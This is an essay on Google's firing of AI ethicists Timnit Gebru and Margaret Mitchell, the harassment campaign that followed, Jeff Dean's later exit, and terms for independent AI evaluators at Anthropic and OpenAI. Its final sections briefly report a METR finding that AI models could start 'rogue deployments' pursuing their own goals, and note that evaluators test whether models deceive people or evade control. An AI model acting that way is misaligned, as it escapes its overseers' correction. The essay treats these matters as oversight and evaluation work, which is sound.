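Google told The Verge that it investigates any allegations and takes "firm action" against employees who violate its policies. In its statement to Bloomberg, Google also called many of the accounts inaccurate. The Verge did not include that denial, and it concluded that the news "further validates" Gebru's position that the problems she raised were part of a pattern.

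The Verge's conclusion is partly right. The reporting shows that Gebru and Mitchell were raising these issues two years before the dispute over the paper, which makes it more believable that Mitchell was collecting evidence of discrimination in January 2021. But their earlier complaints are weak evidence about why Google fired her, because Google kept both women on afterward and promoted one of them.

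### Bengio's resignation

Bengio announced on April 6 that he was leaving to pursue other opportunities and that his last day would be April 28. The Verge's headline said he had resigned "following controversial firings of two top researchers", which suggests a protest, but his farewell email gives little support for that reading. *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group* (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021) reports that he wrote about how hard it was to leave and how much he had learned about organizing a large research team, and that he did not mention Gebru, Mitchell or the dispute.

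Bengio had other reasons to leave. Engadget's *Google has fired another AI ethics leader* (2021) reported that the February reorganization had cut his responsibilities, and that Hanna had said at the time that it pushed him out. He left for Apple after 14 years at Google. The firings may well have influenced him, since he had publicly said he was "stunned" by Gebru's. But he did not give Gebru's treatment as a reason for leaving, as the engineers David Baker and Vinesh Kannan had when they quit earlier that year.

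### The team after 2021

In April 2021 the Ethical AI team still had no leaders, and managers had said only that they would find replacements at some point. Hanna told Bloomberg that it felt like "a holding pattern". The team's study of Waymo's pedestrian detection had resumed, but Waymo would decide whether the researchers could publish it.

Mitchell left without severance pay and worked as a consultant until August, when she joined Hugging Face, a startup that distributes open-source AI tools. She told Tech Brew in *AI-ethics pioneer Margaret Mitchell on her five-year plan* (2021) that she was looking for companies with ethical values "baked into their core", after years of adding them to companies that had started without them.

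In May 2021 Croak announced that Google would double its AI ethics research staff to 200 in the coming years. She gave no timeline or budget, according to Tech Brew's *What on earth are they doing?* (2021). By the end of the year Google had renamed the center Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology and described it as "growing to 200 experts".

The center had probably not reached 200 people by the following spring. Jana (2022), in *Lift as you lead*, put the combined staff of Croak's center and a separate team called Responsible Innovation at "more than 200". In June 2022 Google declined to give Tech Brew any figures, and Hanna said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened". Accounts of the starting point also differ. Reports in February 2021 counted ten teams, Google later wrote of "dozens", and Tulsee Doshi, the center's head of product, told Tech Brew there had been five or six.

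Doshi said that having one organization with one set of leaders made it easier to set goals and work across teams. Others doubted that the center had much power. Blake Lemoine, an engineer there, said that product groups outside research did not have to get ethics reviews from it, so his colleagues had to persuade them that ethics would improve their products. Hanna and Dylan Baker, a software engineer on the Ethical AI team, had left in February 2022 for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded after leaving Google. Baker believed that no amount of funding would change the balance of power, because Google could still fire the whole team at any time.

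Croak was still running the center in January 2023, when she described its recent work in *Google Research, 2022 & beyond* (Croak, 2023). Google's undated biography, *Marian Croak, VP, Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology*, gives her the same title, but neither page shows whether the center or the Ethical AI team still exists in 2026.

Later news about Google's "AI ethics team" may refer to a different team. HyScaler's *Discover Google AI Ethics Team Crumbles As Leader Departs And Faces Restructuring*, a post on a technology vendor's blog, is about Responsible Innovation, which Gebru and Mitchell never led. The post also describes Google's 2023 merger of Google Brain with DeepMind, its London-based AI lab. The Ethical AI team had moved from Google Brain to Croak's center two years earlier, so the merger may not have affected it.

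Google announced in 2026 that Dean was leaving. In *The messy politics behind Google's big AI shakeup* (Field, 2026), a current employee says he was one of the few powerful people at the company still willing to speak out on moral issues such as AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. In December 2020, however, Gebru's team had demanded that he apologize to her.

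## Whether a company can host research that criticizes its products

### Censorship, quality control or advocacy

Gebru accused Google of censorship before she left the company. WIRED (2021) reported that she tweeted about "censorship and intimidation" of AI ethics researchers around the time Kacholia pressed her to confirm that she had withdrawn the Stochastic Parrots paper. The accusation came up again in May 2021, when Google presented LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, at its I/O conference.

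The Verge collected reactions to Google's presentation of LaMDA. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, tweeted that teams spend months preparing such announcements, so the plan for LaMDA "was in place when Google fired Timnit" and tried to stifle her research. Gebru called the presentation "ethics washing", or advertising a concern for ethics while ignoring findings that threaten profits. Bender said she had no confidence that Google was being careful about the risks described in the paper. She added that even if it was, it had deprived itself of "highly relevant expertise" by firing two of the paper's authors.

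Whittaker offers a motive for Google to block the paper, but doesn't show that the people who blocked it acted on that motive. Google was also willing to discuss the paper's main concerns in general terms. In a blog post on LaMDA, Zoubin Ghahramani and Eli Collins of Google warned that language models can absorb biases, mirror hateful speech and repeat misleading information. Bender objected to the lack of detail. For example, Google wrote that it vetted the language it used for training, but didn't say how.

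The word "censorship" also needs some qualification. Two of the seven people who worked on the draft were not Google employees, and Google's order would have let them publish it without their colleagues' names. Readers would have seen the criticism without knowing that Google's own ethics researchers endorsed it. That would still have been a serious loss, because a warning about a technology carries more weight when it comes from people inside a company that builds it.

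Dean acknowledged to CNET after the conference that the firings had caused a "reputational hit" and said the company had to "move past" them. "We are not shy of criticism of our own products," he said, as long as the critics kept to the facts and dealt appropriately with the broad range of Google's work.

A peer reviewer might also ask for accuracy and completeness, but Google was reviewing research about itself, and its requests sometimes went beyond both. In December 2020 Reuters described internal correspondence in which a senior manager told one paper's author to "take great care to strike a positive tone". Another paper lost all its references to Google's products. Vincent (2021) cited these examples along with a tweet by Nicolas Le Roux, a researcher at Google Brain in Montreal, who wrote that Google had checked his submissions for sensitive material but "never for the quality of the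 literature review". Google told The Verge that its reviewers included ethicists and human rights specialists and had improved many papers, which may well be true.

Pedro Domingos and Michael Lissack objected to the paper itself. Lissack read a draft leaked on Reddit and decided that it was an undeclared opinion piece. He said it set out no standards for evaluating evidence, disclosed no competing hypotheses and covered trade-offs too briefly. Domingos promoted this critique on Twitter as showing that the paper was "advocacy disguised as research", according to *Timnit Gebru was fired from Google — then the harassers arrived*.

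The paper's critics were partly right. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" surveys existing findings to argue for a change of course and reports no new experiments on language models. Position papers are a normal kind of academic writing, though, and readers can check this one's claims against its sources. Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist, made a similar criticism of a finished version. He thought it took "one-sided political views" and focused too much on the size of models, but he endorsed most of the content and told people to read it. His assessment seems about right, and it is hard to see how such faults could justify ordering a retraction.

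Domingos also denied that Google had censored the paper or fired Gebru. He tweeted that people who "trash" their company's efforts and threaten to resign shouldn't be surprised if the company lets them. Dean defended Google differently, maintaining that it welcomed criticism and that the paper was not good enough. If Domingos was right about why Google acted, Dean's assurance that it welcomed criticism is less credible.

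### The campaign against Gebru

Neither Domingos nor Lissack had any obvious connection to Gebru's work before December 2020. Domingos was already fighting the ethics reviews at NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference, because he thought reviewers would use them to impose their ideology. Lissack had exposed fraud in the municipal bond market in the 1990s while working at the brokerage Smith Barney, and later pleaded guilty to harassing executives there. He emailed his criticisms of the paper to Domingos, whom he didn't know, then published them as an article and opened a Twitter account to promote it.

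Zoe Schiffer reported in her feature on the harassment that when Gebru tweeted about Google or AI ethics, Lissack would reply, often tagging Domingos. Lissack accused her of insubordination and "attempted extortion", and wrote that she did not belong in any corporate job. Anonymous accounts repeated the attacks, and some of their owners claimed to work at Google.

One such account posted screenshots from Blind, a forum where employees write anonymously about their companies. In them, an apparent Google worker called Gebru unstable. Domingos retweeted the screenshots as "what people inside Google think" of her. Blind checks for a company email address, so the poster may have worked at Google, but a few anonymous posts are a poor guide to opinion at a company that size. When Bender reported the account for harassment, Domingos accused her of dismissing a Latinx, LGBTQ product manager as a "sock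 puppet" (a fake account). Google told The Verge that the supposed product manager did not work there.

Bender was therefore right to doubt the account, though The Verge did not establish who ran it. The Daily Dot reported that some people accused Domingos of creating a sock puppet to amplify the abuse, which he denied. It described a largely one-sided feud in which he sometimes tweeted at Gebru several times in a day after a week or more of silence.

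Domingos had explained his tactics in the online magazine Quillette, advising readers to goad "the cancel crowd" into overreaching and to "mock them mercilessly". When Gebru once swore at him in a tweet, he cited it as an example of how an AI ethicist speaks to a fellow computer scientist. "He wanted to catch me," she told Schiffer. She also found it odd that men who still had their jobs complained about cancel culture when she had lost hers.

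Lissack also pursued the people around her. He reported Bender to her university for "research misconduct" and told Hanna by email that she was "next". He sent threatening messages to a woman who had been collecting screenshots of his tweets. When Schiffer asked about them, he said the woman had organized a campaign to get him banned and that "it had to stop". He called one tweet about a student "an error" and admitted that Twitter had drawn him in directions he might not have wished to go, but compared his treatment there to the Salem witch trials. Twitter suspended his account on February 1 and restored it on February 9. He later deleted it.

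The Verge found false claims about who some of the critics were. Its check of Lissack's résumé was less conclusive. George Washington University did not confirm his visiting professorship, but he then produced an email from a professor there who described him as a "guest lecturer". These findings don't affect whether the paper had the faults he listed, and those faults would not have excused the threats even if all of them were real.

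Gebru held Dean partly responsible for the harassment, saying it would not have been possible without him and that he "enables these people" while keeping his distance from their racism. People had tagged him in many posts about it, yet he said nothing for months. His public statement on December 4 had also given the campaign two of its main claims, that she had resigned and that her paper was not up to standard. Within a week, Domingos was repeating the claim that she had resigned.

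She probably overstated Dean's role, since both men had long histories of picking such fights. But Dean's silence mattered. He didn't write that this behavior had "no place in scientific discourse" until March 1, a month after Lissack's suspension. Dean had little to lose by speaking earlier, and doing so might have discouraged people who thought they were defending him.

### Whether Google's reputation suffered

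The harassment was one way the dispute hurt Gebru and her colleagues. Vincent's April 2021 analysis covered the damage to Google's standing among AI researchers. As evidence, he cited protests by individual academics. Two had withdrawn from a Google research workshop, another had turned down a $60,000 grant, and a fourth had pledged not to take the company's money in future. He also cited the resignations of Bengio and two engineers.

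Vincent also interviewed researchers about their trust in Google's work. Hadas Kress-Gazit, a robotics professor at Cornell who had joined the workshop boycott, said she trusted the papers to be correct but not uncensored: "It'll be the truth but not the whole truth." Scott Niekum of the University of Texas at Austin, who also boycotted the workshop, worried that Google would suppress science that conflicted with its business. David Baker, the engineering director who had resigned over Gebru's treatment, doubted that the company could honestly question the ethics of its own technology. Deb Raji, a fellow at the Mozilla Foundation and a friend of Gebru's, had given up her plan to work in industry and chosen academia.

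Others were less troubled. Several researchers told Vincent they would still work with Google and that interference came with a job in an industry lab. One professor, who had taken Google's money before, saw no coherent principle that allowed grants from the Department of Defense but not from Google. Another researcher recalled that Microsoft had closed a Silicon Valley lab in 2014 and dismissed more than 50 leading computer scientists with little warning. Many thought only better public funding would solve the problem.

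These interviews are good evidence that Google lost some trust in 2021 because of the firings, particularly among people who studied fairness and ethics, but much weaker evidence of lasting harm to the company. Kress-Gazit herself called the boycotters "a drop in the ocean" compared with the number of academics who collaborated with Google, and Vincent conceded that nobody could calculate the long-term effect.

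Five years later, there is little sign that the firings kept Google from building leading AI systems. Field wrote in August 2026 that people widely saw Google as the most successful of the established technology giants in AI, though slower than OpenAI and Anthropic. According to an episode of The Verge's Decoder that month, Google's Gemini 3 model had been the best available for a few weeks, but its newer 3.5 models had fallen well behind. Google has also lost prominent researchers, but they and their colleagues mostly give more recent reasons than the firings. Three current and two former employees of Google DeepMind, the company's main AI lab, told Fortune (2026) about cash-heavy offers from rivals, the appeal of stock in companies about to go public, falling morale and frustration at Google's place in the AI race.

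Ethics did play a part in some departures. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI, and several employees said publicly that they had resigned over the deal, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Vincent was right that researchers would leave Google over its values. But these employees objected to military uses of AI, and there is no good evidence that the events of 2020 and 2021 influenced them.

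### Dean's departure

Dean left in August 2026 after 27 years to found Discovery Loop, a startup that aims to automate experiments in science and engineering. Pichai said they were parting on good terms, and Google is investing in the startup, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams* (2026).

By then Dean was himself a critic of sorts. In March he had signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit over being labeled a supply chain risk by the Defense Department, which had applied the label after the company refused to drop its limits on military use. In April Google agreed to let the Pentagon put its AI to "any lawful use". In *The messy politics behind Google's big AI shakeup*, Field quoted outside observers who speculated that the Pentagon deal had contributed to Dean's exit.

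On The Verge's podcast Decoder, host Nilay Patel told Field that Dean and Demis Hassabis, who was stepping down as head of Google DeepMind, "were moral leaders in addition to technical leaders" and had kept Google from doing a lot of things. Field's article is more careful and attributes its strongest praise to an anonymous employee, who called the loss of Dean a blow to "morality and basic human decency" at Google. Patel presented a source's opinion as his own description, and it would be a mistake to treat his remark as The Verge's verdict on Dean.

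Neither piece mentions Gebru or Mitchell. Both are mainly about the reorganization and Google's standing in the AI race, so a full history of Dean's career would have been out of place. But how Dean responded when his own researchers criticized Google's technology is relevant to who upheld the company's values, and The Verge had covered his response at length in 2020 and 2021. His objections to surveillance and autonomous weapons appear sincere, but he may still have handled Gebru's paper badly.

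The two cases also suggest that seniority helps. Dean publicly backed a company in a legal fight with the government while Google was seeking the government's business, and he left five months later with an investment from Google. Gebru lost her job the day after she set conditions in an email. The circumstances differ in many ways, but a research team can't rely on tolerance that is given only to its most senior colleagues.

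### Research from outside

Gebru's answer was to start the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Researchers at an independent institute don't work for the companies whose products they criticize, but they also have no right to see inside those companies, so they have to rely on what the companies release or other people uncover.

Since the fall of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have been experimenting with letting outside organizations work inside their companies and publish what they find. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. It also mentioned early discussions with Hugging Face, the company Mitchell joined after Google fired her. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according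 to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require redactions. Three weeks after the announcement, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose these redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to rely on METR's account of what it showed.

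OpenAI's program is narrower. Chief executive Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, and in November the company named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but thought the program fell short of Altman's promise. He also thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

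The published terms, including those in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, differ in what each company can hold back:

| Evaluator and company | What the company can keep out of the report | What the evaluator can reveal about the limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (November assessment) | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on the missing material |
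| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable | How redactions affect the conclusions, and when OpenAI refuses to confirm what employees said |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions |

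The most troubling restriction is on Transluce, which can report publicly only on models that OpenAI chooses to release. If Transluce found something alarming in a model that OpenAI used only internally, the public would not learn of it from Transluce's report, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would see it in the unredacted version.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lets the company ask assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's September principles included time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it is harder to justify for criticism of a company's choices, which gives nobody a way to attack its systems.

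Google has also let outsiders publish serious criticism of its models, at least when its main competitors received the same criticism. Google DeepMind was one of four companies that worked with METR on a study of their internal models in early 2026. The companies shared their most capable models and then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR judged that AI models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which they would pursue goals of their own, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*.

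Terms like these would have helped Gebru in some ways. Apollo's agreement doesn't allow a finding to be redacted just because it is unfavorable, and Transluce can appeal to executives and the board committee if it disagrees with a redaction. Gebru could not even get a written copy of the objections to her paper. Her draft also relied heavily on published research, so a company that could remove only confidential information could have cut little.

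But only outside organizations have these rights, not a company's own researchers. Apollo cannot even publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. The evaluators also agree on the scope of their work with the company. At OpenAI they are examining whether models deceive people or evade their developers' control, and whether the company would notice. Bender and Gebru asked whether anyone should be building ever larger models and who would bear the costs. Those questions are outside the scope of all four assessments.
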